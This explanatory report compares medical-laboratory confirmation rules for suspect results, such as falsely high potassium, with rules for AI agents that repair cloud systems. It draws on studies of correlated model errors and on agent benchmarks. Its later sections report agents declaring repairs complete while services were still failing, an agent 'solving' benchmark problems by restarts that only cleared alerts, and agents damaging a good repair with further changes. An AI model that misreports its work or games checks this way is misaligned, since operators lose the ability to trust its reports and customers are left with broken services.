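*Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* (Kammawal and Kamawal, 2026) describes an elderly man whose potassium measured 7.1 mmol/L, then 7.4 on a repeat test. The repeat probably used a new sample, because his white cell count also changed, from 168 billion to 178 billion per litre. Neither sample was hemolyzed, his kidneys were working and his ECG was normal. The doctors then used a bedside analyser to test whole blood from an artery, and the potassium was 4.3. They gave him no potassium-lowering drugs.

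The first two results were probably high for the same reason. The laboratory let the blood clot and then spun it in a centrifuge, which can break fragile white cells like his. The bedside analyser measures blood within minutes and without a centrifuge. *Pseudohyperkalemia Associated With Leukemia* recommends this kind of test whenever leukemia makes a high potassium result doubtful.

The same bedside analyser can correct a laboratory error caused by white cells, but it would be a poor choice if the suspected error were hemolysis, as the false bedside readings in Oregon showed. In that case, a laboratory test can correct the bedside result.

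No single method is always right, even among leukemia patients. The potassium reading is usually higher in serum (from clotted blood) than in plasma (from unclotted blood). *Pseudohyperkalemia in a Patient With Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* describes the reverse, in which plasma gives the falsely high reading. One explanation is that clotting traps and protects the fragile white cells, whereas in plasma they float freely and break. Such a patient needs a serum test, which would give the less accurate reading in other patients.

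### Rules that specify the repeat

Some established medical rules require confirmation and also specify what kind of repeat will do:

| Rule | Usual confirmation | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnosis in the US | An antibody test of a different design, then a test for the virus's genetic material if the first two disagree | A substance in the blood that triggers the first test | Wrong patient's blood, if all the tests use one tube |
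| US federal workplace drug testing | Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, on another portion of the same urine | A medicine that the quick first test mistakes for a drug | Another person's urine |
| Blood culture for bacteria | A second culture from a separate needle puncture | Skin bacteria that contaminated one culture | Contamination of both cultures |
| Diabetes diagnosis in the US | A second abnormal result, from a different test or from the same test at another time | A temporary rise, or interference with one test | Wrong patient's blood, if both tests use one sample |

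The choice of repeat depends on the most likely error. Skin bacteria often contaminate blood cultures, and analyzing the first bottle more carefully would not expose this error because the bacteria are in the bottle. A second puncture helps because the same contaminant is unlikely to get in twice. In a drug test, the urine usually comes from the right person, and the main worry is that the quick test reacts to the wrong chemical. The laboratory can therefore test another portion of the same urine, as long as it uses a different method.

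The diabetes rule waives the second test for a patient who has classic symptoms and a glucose of at least 11.1 mmol/L. The symptoms count as the second piece of evidence, and a fault in the blood test could not have caused them.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a healthy patient has a probability *a* of a falsely alarming first reading. Suppose also that, when this happens, whatever spoiled the first reading has a probability *c* of spoiling the repeat as well. If it does not, the repeat can still go wrong for some unrelated reason, again with probability *a*. The probability that both readings are falsely alarming is then

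*a*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*).

If *a* is 5% and the two readings share no causes of error (*c* = 0), both mislead in 0.25% of healthy patients, or one in 400. If *c* is 0.8, both mislead in about 4%, which is hardly better than the 5% for a single reading.

The table applies the formula to an invented group of 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have the problem. For simplicity, every reading detects all 300. The first reading also gives a false alarm for 485 of the 9,700 healthy patients, so only 38% of the alarms are true.

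| *c* | Healthy patients with two false alarms | Number of such patients | Share of confirmed alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 24 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 116 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 255 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 393 | 43% |
| 1 | 5% | 485 | 38% |

If a shared cause affects the result of every repeat, repeating the same test more times cannot reduce the remaining false alarms below *a* × *c*, which is 4% when *c* is 0.8. For Jennifer Rufer's repeated hCG tests, *c* was close to 1.

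The value of *c* depends on the error and the repeat. Suppose hemolysis causes 80% of a hospital's false potassium alarms, and brief analyser faults cause the rest. Rerunning the same sample always reproduces the hemolysis and never the analyser fault, so *c* is 0.8. If one in ten patients whose first sample was hemolyzed also has a hemolyzed second sample, *c* for a new sample is 0.08. Both readings are then wrong in about 0.6% of healthy patients, compared with 4% for the rerun.

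A hospital or a computer operator can estimate *c* from past false alarms by counting how often a given repeat also gave a false alarm. When both readings have the same error rate, *c* also equals the correlation between their errors, which researchers have measured for language models.

### Asking the same model again

A repair agent may make a mistake because the telemetry is wrong or because the model misreads it. If the telemetry is wrong, asking the model again is like rerunning a spoiled specimen, since the second answer relies on the same bad data. If the model misread accurate telemetry, a second answer might differ, because language models choose their words partly at random.

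*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often repeated wrong answers match. Two sizes of the Qwen3 model answered each question eight times, with step-by-step reasoning on or off. One set of science questions had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The smaller model's wrong answers on that set matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model size and question set.

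Reasoning still made the models wrong less often overall, and it cut the share of questions that they got wrong more than half the time by a factor of about 2.7. Repetition also had some value. On a set of mathematics problems, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single answer.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), an evaluation of models on the American law school entrance test, reports that when GPT-5 missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. A majority vote corrected 18 answers out of 1,037 questions. A rule that lets an agent act when it gives the same diagnosis five times would therefore stop only a few of its confident mistakes.

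### Asking a second model

A model from another company may repeat the first model's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between models that were both accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

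Researchers often convert the correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* models have an average error correlation *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones.

| Source | Models and task | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built on five small open models, choosing the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
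| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, same task | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models, deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt, checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested the most capable models in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The shared-error formula gives nearly the same result. With an error rate of 8% and *c* = 0.56, two models are both wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

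Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the 9% counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreement. But Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

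Studies disagree on whether changing the provider helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same figure for leading models from different companies (0.42) as for three of Google's models (0.40). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

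An independent reading is useful only if it is also accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, pairing a leading model with a small open one produced the lowest correlation, 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without any small models.

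These experiments tested questions and judgments, not telemetry, so the correlation between two models diagnosing the same outage could be higher or lower. The models also received correct information in every experiment. If an alert is false, two models that see only that alert start with the same error, however different their training. Using a second model is therefore most like rerunning the specimen on another analyser, which can expose a fault in the first analyser but not in the specimen.

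### More evidence or more reasoning

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents gather the evidence their diagnoses need. They caused 754 faults in two online applications, a shop and a train-booking service, and recorded the state of the system each time. The agents then queried the recordings, so the same query always returned the same answer. For each fault, the researchers listed the facts that would establish the cause and allowed for different ways of finding them.

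The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, made the most queries per fault in the shop, but 45% of them exactly repeated an earlier query. It gathered complete evidence for only 19% of the faults. GPT-5 almost never repeated a query, but it tended to stop too soon. In 33% of the shop's faults, it named the right cause without complete evidence. The researchers examined 100 such cases from three models and found that in 73, the agent stopped as soon as it saw a telling error message, before tracing the error to its source.

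The researchers also compared ways of organising an investigation, all with the model GLM-5.1. In one version, the agent checked its diagnosis against the evidence and could investigate further. In another, the model worked inside the coding agent Codex, which made many more queries.

| Version | Complete evidence, shop | Complete evidence, train booking | Correct diagnoses, shop | Correct diagnoses, train booking |
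|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 68% | 38% | 81% | 55% |
| Agent that reviews its own diagnosis | 68% | 36% | 84% | 57% |
| Codex | 83% | 81% | 86% | 67% |

The agent that reviewed itself processed 39% more text than the basic agent on the shop and 78% more on the train-booking service, but its evidence was no more complete. Codex also processed more text than the basic agent, but part of that text came from new queries. The versions differed in other ways, so the extra queries may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an operator who wants an agent to check its work should probably ask for a new reading before asking for another review of the same evidence.

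A new reading can share an error with the old one if the agent reuses a suspect setting. In one of the train-booking faults, the login service was trying to reach its database at port 34001, a numbered entry point on the database's machine. The agent tested the same port, saw the connection fail, and correctly blamed a wrong port number. But it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. The test would have failed the same way if the database had been down. Wang and colleagues also saw agents choose a wrong port themselves and then treat the failed connection as a symptom of the outage.

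### Second readings for a repair agent

An agent that doubts an alert can choose among several second readings:

| Second reading | Closest medical equivalent | What it can expose | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same stored metric again | Rerun | A failed query | Any error in the stored data |
| Ask the same model again | Second look at the same result | An occasional slip in reasoning | False data and habitual misreadings |
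| Ask another model about the same data | Rerun on another analyser | A mistake peculiar to the first model | False data and misreadings that both models share |
| Wait for a fresh reading from the same monitor | New sample, same method | A brief fault | A broken or mislabelled monitor |
| Send a test request from outside the system | New sample, different method | A broken monitor or monitoring connection | A wrong address or login in the test |

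Suppose the online shop's monitor reports that the database is down. The agent could place a test order as a customer would, from a computer on another company's network. If the order goes through, the database must be working for at least some customers. A broken link between the monitor and the database could not make the order succeed.

The test has to depend on the database. If the agent only loads the shop's front page, it may receive a stored copy that would appear even if the database were down. Writing a test record and reading it back would be safer. A failed test is harder to interpret, since the fault could lie in the database, the network or the test itself. The agent can send a similar request to a service that it knows is working. If that fails too, the test is probably at fault. This control serves the same purpose as the control materials that a laboratory runs each day.

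One successful request can also miss a partial failure. If 10% of orders are failing, a single test order has a 90% chance of succeeding. If the failures are random, twenty test orders have only a 12% chance of all succeeding (0.9<sup>20</sup>). But if the problem affects only customers in one region, twenty orders from another region could all succeed.

A test request from outside the system can show whether customers are affected, but not which repair the system needs. During GitHub's Monday outage, such a test would have supported the alert, because the site was slow. The software would also have had to check the load on the database and how much data its replacement held in memory to predict that a failover would make things worse.

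## Deciding whether to act before confirmation arrives

Patients and computer systems can get worse while somebody waits for a second reading. The patient whose potassium rose from 7.4 to 8.4 mmol/L nearly died during such a wait, and the UK transfusion scheme linked 15 deaths in 2025 to delayed transfusions. A rule that always requires confirmation will cause some harm, so whoever writes it has to decide when a doctor or an agent may act first.

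### Harm from waiting for a repeat

In the survey of 86 laboratories by Lehman and colleagues, 20% reported at least one case in the past year in which the hospital's clinicians believed that a result delayed by a repeat test had harmed a patient's care. Geaghan calls these incidents adverse events, but the survey recorded only what clinicians believed. Lehman told Paxton that the answers probably reflect the opinion of whoever filled in the form, and that repeats probably rarely harm patients.

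The share of laboratories with an incident is also much larger than the share of repeats that cause one. Twenty per cent of the 86 laboratories is about 17. If all 86 repeated 1,000 critical results a year, and each of those 17 had one incident, about one repeat in 5,000 would have caused harm. The real rate could be several times higher, because some laboratories may have had more than one incident.

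But routine reruns almost never turn a critical result into a normal one, so even a small risk from delay may outweigh their benefit. In a quarter of the laboratories, the median delay was at least 10 to 14 minutes. Geaghan cites another study in which 99.3% of 2,308 repeats did not differ significantly from the first result, and the average delay was 35 to 42 minutes, depending on the test.

A Kaiser hospital in San Francisco stopped repeating critical results in 2008. According to Paxton, six months of monitoring found no reportable problems with patient care. The emergency department at Lehman's hospital asked its laboratory to stop routine repeats because they slowed doctors' decisions.

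A laboratory can phone the doctor before rerunning a result, so that the doctor can examine the patient, order an ECG and prepare treatment in the meantime. An agent can likewise notify an engineer immediately, even if the repair has to wait for a second reading.

### When doctors treat first

The UK guideline by Alfonzo and colleagues recommends urgent treatment if either potassium is 6.5 mmol/L or more or the ECG suggests severely high potassium. It also recommends an urgent ECG for hospital patients with a reading of 6.0 or above.

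An ECG with signs of high potassium independently confirms the blood result, because cells bursting in the sample tube cannot affect the patient's ECG. Treating because of the ECG is therefore less of an exception to the confirmation rule than it seems, and the test takes only minutes. The signs do have to match the suspected problem. The 54-year-old man who died after treatment for a potassium reading of 5.9 had an abnormal ECG, but it suggested low potassium.

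Treating a potassium reading of 6.5 mmol/L when the ECG is normal is a real exception to the confirm-first rule, because only the blood test supports the treatment. Doctors cannot safely wait for the ECG to change, since many patients with high potassium have normal tracings. For a faster second reading in an emergency, the guideline recommends measuring potassium with a bedside blood gas analyser while waiting for the laboratory result.

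A normal bedside result is more informative than a high one. Hemolysis can only raise the measured potassium, so a bedside reading of 4.3 makes a true level of 6.8 very unlikely, unless the patient was treated between the two samples. A second high reading could come from another hemolyzed sample, and most bedside analysers cannot detect hemolysis.

If doctors suspect a false result, the guideline recommends paired samples, one clotted and one unclotted. Staff should draw both gently from a large vein, and the laboratory should measure them promptly. A much higher potassium reading in the clotted sample would suggest that platelets or white cells had released potassium in the tube.

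The choice of first treatment also limits the harm from a mistake. When the ECG shows signs of high potassium, doctors start with calcium. If the potassium reading turns out to be false, calcium will not have lowered the patient's potassium too far, as insulin might. However, the evidence for calcium is poor. A 2025 review by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation found no evidence for or against it, and in July 2026 Alfonzo and colleagues downgraded their recommendation to a suggestion. They strongly recommend treating severe cases urgently, but that advice also rests on low-quality evidence.

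### Deadlines that depend on the first result

Some rules always require confirmation but set an earlier deadline when the first result is worse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses this approach for lead in children's blood. Clinics often screen children with a drop of blood from the finger, and lead dust on the skin can make the reading falsely high. A raised result therefore needs confirmation with blood from a vein, where contamination is less likely. The UK potassium guideline sets similar deadlines for unexpected results outside hospital:

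| Test | First result | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, micrograms per decilitre | 3.5–9 | New sample within 3 months |
| Lead | 10–19 | New sample within 1 month |
| Lead | 20–44 | New sample within 2 weeks |
| Lead | 45 or more | New sample within 48 hours |
| Potassium, mmol/L | 5.5–5.9 | New sample within 3 days |
| Potassium | 6.0–6.4 | New sample within 1 day |
| Potassium | 6.5 or more | Immediate hospital assessment and treatment |

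The lead schedule always requires the second test, because lead usually does its damage over weeks or months and a two-day wait adds little harm. A potassium of 6.5 can stop the heart much sooner, so patients in the highest potassium category go straight to hospital.

Gradual computer faults could have deadlines too. An agent has time for a second reading if a disk will fill up next week, but not if it will fill up in three minutes. The agent would need to know how fast the disk is filling as well as how full it is.

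### The treatment threshold

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer calculated how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. If no further test is available, treatment does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

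*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 20 and *H* is 10, measured on the same scale, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 33%.

A test gives the doctor a third option. Suppose the test is always right and its drawbacks, including any risk to the patient, total *C*. Testing is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *C*/*B*, and better than treating immediately when *p* is below 1 − *C*/*H*. With *C* = 0.5, the doctor should do nothing when *p* is below 2.5%, test when it is between 2.5% and 95%, and treat without testing when it is above 95%.

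Real tests are sometimes wrong, and Pauker and Kassirer's full formulas account for this. An unreliable test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile, because the doctor accepts the test's drawbacks and may still make the wrong decision afterwards.

### Children with hemolyzed samples

The lower limit matters when a high potassium result is very unlikely to be true. *Do I need to repeat the potassium level in a hemolyzed sample* (Guyther, 2022) summarises a study of five years of records from patients under 18. Hemolyzed samples from 187 patients showed high potassium. Doctors repeated the test in 145, and only three (2%) really had high potassium. All three had chronic kidney failure or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid), either of which would have made a doctor suspect high potassium anyway.

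The children whose potassium was not high had normal results on two kidney tests, urea nitrogen and creatinine. Guyther concludes that a repeat may be unnecessary when both are normal, but wants larger studies before doctors adopt this as a rule.

The study strongly supports waiting before treatment, since 98% of the repeated results were false alarms. It is less certain that doctors can also skip the repeat. At a 2% chance of true high potassium, a perfectly accurate repeat is worthwhile if the benefit of treating a real case is more than about 50 times the burden of repeating the test. A second needle is unpleasant for a child, but untreated high potassium can be fatal, so the benefit could easily be that large.

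For children with normal kidney tests, the chance is probably lower. None of the 142 children with false results had abnormal kidney tests. If all three true cases did, the study found no true cases among 142 children with normal tests. The 95% confidence interval for that result still reaches about 2.6%, or one child in 39. Doctors also chose which children to retest, and the 42 they did not retest may have differed.

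Normal signs elsewhere can also make a computer alert less believable. If customers' orders are succeeding at the usual rate, an alert that the shop's database is down is probably false. A doctor might skip a second test on a child, but an agent has no reason to skip one here because testing the database again takes so little effort.

### Two invented repairs

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas include the risk of a test but not the harm of waiting for its result. Let *D* be the harm of delaying a treatment that the patient needs. Treating at once causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*H* from false alarms. Waiting costs *pD* + *C*, because only patients who need treatment suffer from the delay, while every patient bears the cost of the test. If the test settles the question, the doctor should wait when

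(1 − *p*)*H* > *pD* + *C*.

Equivalently, waiting is better when *p* is below (*H* − *C*) / (*H* + *D*).

Suppose an agent receives an alert that has a 90% chance of being true. Waiting for a check would delay a needed repair, which is equivalent to losing five minutes of service (*D* = 5). Running the check is itself equivalent to losing half a minute (*C* = 0.5). In the first case, the repair is to restart a spare copy of a program, which would lose one minute of service if the copy was healthy. In the second, the repair is to rebuild a database, which would lose ten hours of service if the database was healthy.

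| | Restart a spare copy | Rebuild a database |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the alert is false (*H*) | 1 | 600 |
| Average harm of acting now, (1 − *p*)*H* | 0.1 | 60 |
| Average cost of waiting, *pD* + *C* | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Act | Wait |
| Act without a check if *p* is above | 8.3% | 99.1% |

The alert is equally believable in both cases, so a rule based only on the agent's confidence, such as "act if at least 90% sure", would give the wrong answer for the database. At *p* = 0.9, the two choices are equally good when *H* is 50. The agent's rule therefore needs a different limit for each kind of repair.

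The speed of the check matters too. If the agent can test the spare copy in two seconds, *D* falls to about 0.03, and *C* might be 0.01. The total for waiting is then about 0.04, less than the 0.1 for acting at once, so the agent should wait for the check before even the harmless restart. An agent rarely has a good reason to skip a check that takes seconds. The case for acting first is strongest when the only useful check is slow, for example because a person has to inspect something.

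Devera and colleagues give doctors similar advice without a formula. They recommend readily repeating a test when the test carries little risk compared with the wrong treatment.

### When the chance of a true alarm is uncertain

An operator seldom knows *p* exactly, but this hardly matters for the two invented repairs. If *p* is anywhere from 50% to 98%, the agent should restart the spare copy at once but check before it rebuilds the database.

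Uncertainty matters when the range includes the limit. Suppose a failover has an *H* of 50, so the limit is 90%, and *p* is equally likely to be 80% or 95%:

| Chance that the alert is true | Average harm of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 2.5 | 5.25 | Act |
| Average of the two (87.5%) | 6.25 | 4.875 | Wait |

An agent that must decide before learning more should use the average. Here it should wait, because acting would lose more if the figure is 80% than waiting would if it is 95%.

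The probability that an alert is true should be estimated from records of similar alerts, because an agent's stated confidence may be too high. For a rare alert, there may never be enough records. To be 95% confident that at least 99.1% of database alerts are true, an operator would need about 330 consecutive true alerts. Few companies will ever have that many alerts calling for a rebuild, so the agent should always check before rebuilding.

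A low *p* can also make it better to check before restarting. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, only about 3% of the alerts were true. At that rate, the expected loss is 0.97 from restarting immediately and 0.65 from waiting, so the agent should check first. Restarts that are harmless one at a time can do serious damage together, as the removal of healthy machines did at AWS, so *H* has to account for everything else the agent is doing in response to the same signal.

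The agent may also be wrong about *H*, as the one at PocketOS was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the "spare" copy is actually the live database, and that restarting it by mistake would cause a loss of 600. The average *H* becomes 60.9 and the expected loss from acting at once is about 6.1, so the agent should wait. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance that the copy is live exceeds about 8%.

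The rule also assumes that the check settles the question. Suppose a check detects every real failure but also repeats 80% of false alarms. A second alarm then raises *p* only from 90% to 91.8%, far below the 99.1% needed for the database. To reach 99.1% in one step, the check would have to rule out at least 92% of false alarms. An agent without such a check should ask a person for help.

### A small action followed by a new measurement

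Doctors and agents can sometimes avoid choosing between waiting and full treatment by taking an action that does little harm if the alarm is false, then measuring again before doing more. This lowers *H* in the formula without increasing the delay.

Devera and colleagues advise caution about giving several potassium-lowering drugs at once, even when a patient needs prompt treatment. They suggest that hospitals' standard treatment orders should include a repeat potassium test, or even schedule one automatically. Alfonzo and colleagues suggest testing potassium 1, 2, 4, 6 and 24 hours after doctors identify and treat moderate or severe high potassium, at a minimum. These tests show whether the treatment worked and whether potassium rises again as the drugs wear off. Staff should also measure blood sugar nine times in the six hours after giving insulin, which can lower it too far.

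A measurement taken after treatment may not show whether the first result was true, as with the 81-year-old woman with leukemia. A doctor who cannot wait for confirmation can still draw a new sample before giving the first drug. Similarly, an agent can save the current readings and logs before a restart erases them.

In the invented failover example, the agent could send 5% of customers to the standby database first, if the shop's software allows it. If the standby is slow, only those customers suffer, so *H* falls from 50 to about 2.5. The agent can also compare them with the other 95%. If errors fall only among the customers on the standby, the move probably helped, but if errors fall equally in both groups, the fault probably ended by itself.

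A database rebuild is harder to divide, but the agent can prepare for one. It could restore a backup onto a separate machine while it checks the alert, and delete the copy if the alert is false. Similarly, the Saudi hospital prepared platelets for the man with suspected dengue.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a rollback, which engineers often treat as a safe, reversible repair, can be risky when a company releases many changes quickly. Returning to an old version may also remove security patches and repairs added since. They favour switches that turn off only the faulty part of a program. This smaller change is less likely to affect anything else, and engineers can reverse it quickly.

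Repeating a reversible action can also do harm, as it did when AWS's software kept removing machines and putting them back, so an agent needs a limit on retries. If a small action does not change the reading, the agent should consider whether the reading is wrong before trying a larger action.

### How Stratus undoes failed repairs

The Stratus agent turns this approach into a fixed procedure, in which it can make a change only if there is a matching way to reverse it (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*). The software rejects irreversible changes or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup disk instead.

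Stratus first calculates how badly the system is doing:

severity = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*.

*A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service targets and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each one counts. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with five alerts, two broken targets and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15.

The agent records the state of the system and carries out a plan of up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change anything. It then recalculates the severity. If severity has risen, or the whole system has crashed, the agent undoes its changes in reverse order. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an attempt to install a faulty version of a program raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

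Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone solved only one more problem, which suggests that failed repairs had left the system harder to repair. Stratus needed at least one retry in over 80% of the problems and five or more in over 30%. The test was small and used a model that is now old. A newer model might succeed more often on the first attempt, but the benefit of returning to a known state probably does not depend much on the model.

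If the undo works perfectly and severity is measured correctly, the procedure guarantees that severity will not end up higher than it started. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or another company's system. An agent cannot take back an email that a customer has read. The guarantee also applies only after each plan has finished or been reversed. In another of their examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade before falling to 11, and customers would experience the higher severity even though the upgrade succeeds.

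False telemetry weakens the guarantee further, because alerts are part of the severity score. If a broken monitor keeps sending an alert, Stratus will keep treating the problem as unsolved and may try up to nine more repairs on a healthy system. Undoing a change limits the damage from a mistaken repair, but the agent still needs a second reading to tell whether a repair was necessary.

Stratus's results come from test environments, as does much of the other evidence. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 mapping study, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

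### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

If an agent can measure again and change course, it may not need the right diagnosis at the start. In SREGym, the benchmark of live applications, Clark and colleagues compared repairs after correct and incorrect diagnoses:

| Agent | Model | Noise | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus | Sonnet 4.6 | No | 89% | 62% |
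| Stratus | Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 77% | 44% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | No | 68% | 22% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | No | 84% | 54% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 86% | 60% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | No | 76% | 35% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Yes | 78% | 39% |

Agents succeeded after a wrong diagnosis in two main ways. Some matched a familiar symptom to a repair that happened to work, and others saw that the failure had continued after their first repair and tried another explanation. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

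Agents repaired problems 25 to 46 percentage points more often when their diagnosis was correct. Some of this gap may be because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. But the results suggest that an agent can sometimes restore service before it understands the cause, as an engineer does by restarting a program.

These results provide little evidence about repairs after a false alert, because every SREGym problem contains a real fault that a persistent agent may eventually find. On a healthy system, each further attempt can only add risk. The benchmark also checks the system at the end, so a run can count as successful even if an earlier attempt temporarily made things worse.

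A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a suitable repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. It also cites a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. That gap is a further reason to involve a person before an agent rebuilds a database.

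### When the alert clears but the fault remains

An agent that measures again after a small repair can still be misled if it checks only the alert. Clark and colleagues report that a program that only restarts components can "solve" eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark. The restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested Stratus. In eight of the 18 problems, the software that created the fault could not recognise a restarted component, so the fault did not return. Stratus took advantage of this by restarting the failing components one by one. It solved nine problems in total, so restarts may account for most of its successes. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting components may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

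A restart can still be a good mitigation if it restores service while engineers look for the cause. Closing the incident because the alert has cleared is a mistake. In the memory fault described by Zhao and colleagues, a restart would lower response times, but the alert would return when the memory filled up again.

Fu and colleagues tested for this directly. They ran ten combinations of model and agent software on their benchmark of 20 problems in copies of real applications, making 3,000 attempts in total. After an agent declared a repair complete, the benchmark measured the service for three minutes while customer traffic continued. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to test whether the repair lasted.

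The best combination succeeded in about 64% of attempts. Of the 1,948 failures across all combinations, 782 involved a repair that failed after a restart or when the trigger returned. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some failures belong to both groups.

Agents that carried out every step of the correct repair still passed only 59% of the time. Some stopped while a queue of delayed work was still draining. Others removed the cause but left damage, such as duplicate records, that kept the service outside its limits. Waiting would have helped with the queue but not with the duplicate records.

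Other agents spoiled a good repair by continuing to change things. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for agents that kept making changes. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because an agent is more likely to keep working if the service has not recovered. But some of the later changes clearly did damage, such as raising a limit on database connections too far after setting it correctly, or moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

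After a repair, an agent should measure the service under normal traffic for long enough to see whether queues are shrinking, and should make no new change without evidence that one is needed. Restarting the service again would test whether the repair lasts but could interrupt customers, so it is safer to restart a test copy, or one machine while others carry the traffic.

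## A set of confirmation rules for one repair agent

Nobody appears to have published laboratory-style confirmation rules for repair agents. The closest proposal is *When Systems Flatline*, a USENIX conference talk that applies emergency medicine and surgical checklists to human incident response. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract that sets out, for each level of authority, which tools an agent may use, what evidence is required and which checks it cannot skip, but the contract is based on research into computing and automation.

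The agent in *PACE-SIMS* (2026), which runs an instrument that analyses materials, already follows a rule much like taking a new blood sample. If a measurement fails a quality check although the instrument's settings are normal, the agent measures once more, at a fresh spot on the material. The rules proposed here for a repair agent are new, and nobody has tested them as a set.

### Which practices to carry over

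Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about operational systems from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested idea, E1 is a test on public or artificial data, E2 is a replay of past incidents, E3 is live use or a user study, and E4 is a controlled comparison of outcomes. The last column of the table grades each laboratory practice on this scale.

| Practice | Decision | Reason | Evidence from hospitals | Evidence for agents |
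|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identifiers | Adopt | A check of under a second can stop a repair to the wrong machine | Moderate: large comparisons of hospitals | E0, plus incident reports |
| Warnings that travel with the reading | Adopt | A number without its warning looks reliable | Weak: single cases | E0 |
| Comparison with a baseline | Adapt | A new release can change what is normal | Strong for blood groups, weak for potassium | E1 |
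| Rerun | Leave out | Rereading a stored value repeats any error in it | Strong evidence of little benefit | E1 |
| Independent confirmation | Adopt | It can expose errors that a rerun repeats | Moderate: small studies and many cases | E1, indirect |
| Treat-first list | Adapt | The list should name low-harm actions as well as alarming readings | Weak: guidelines based on low-quality evidence | E0 |
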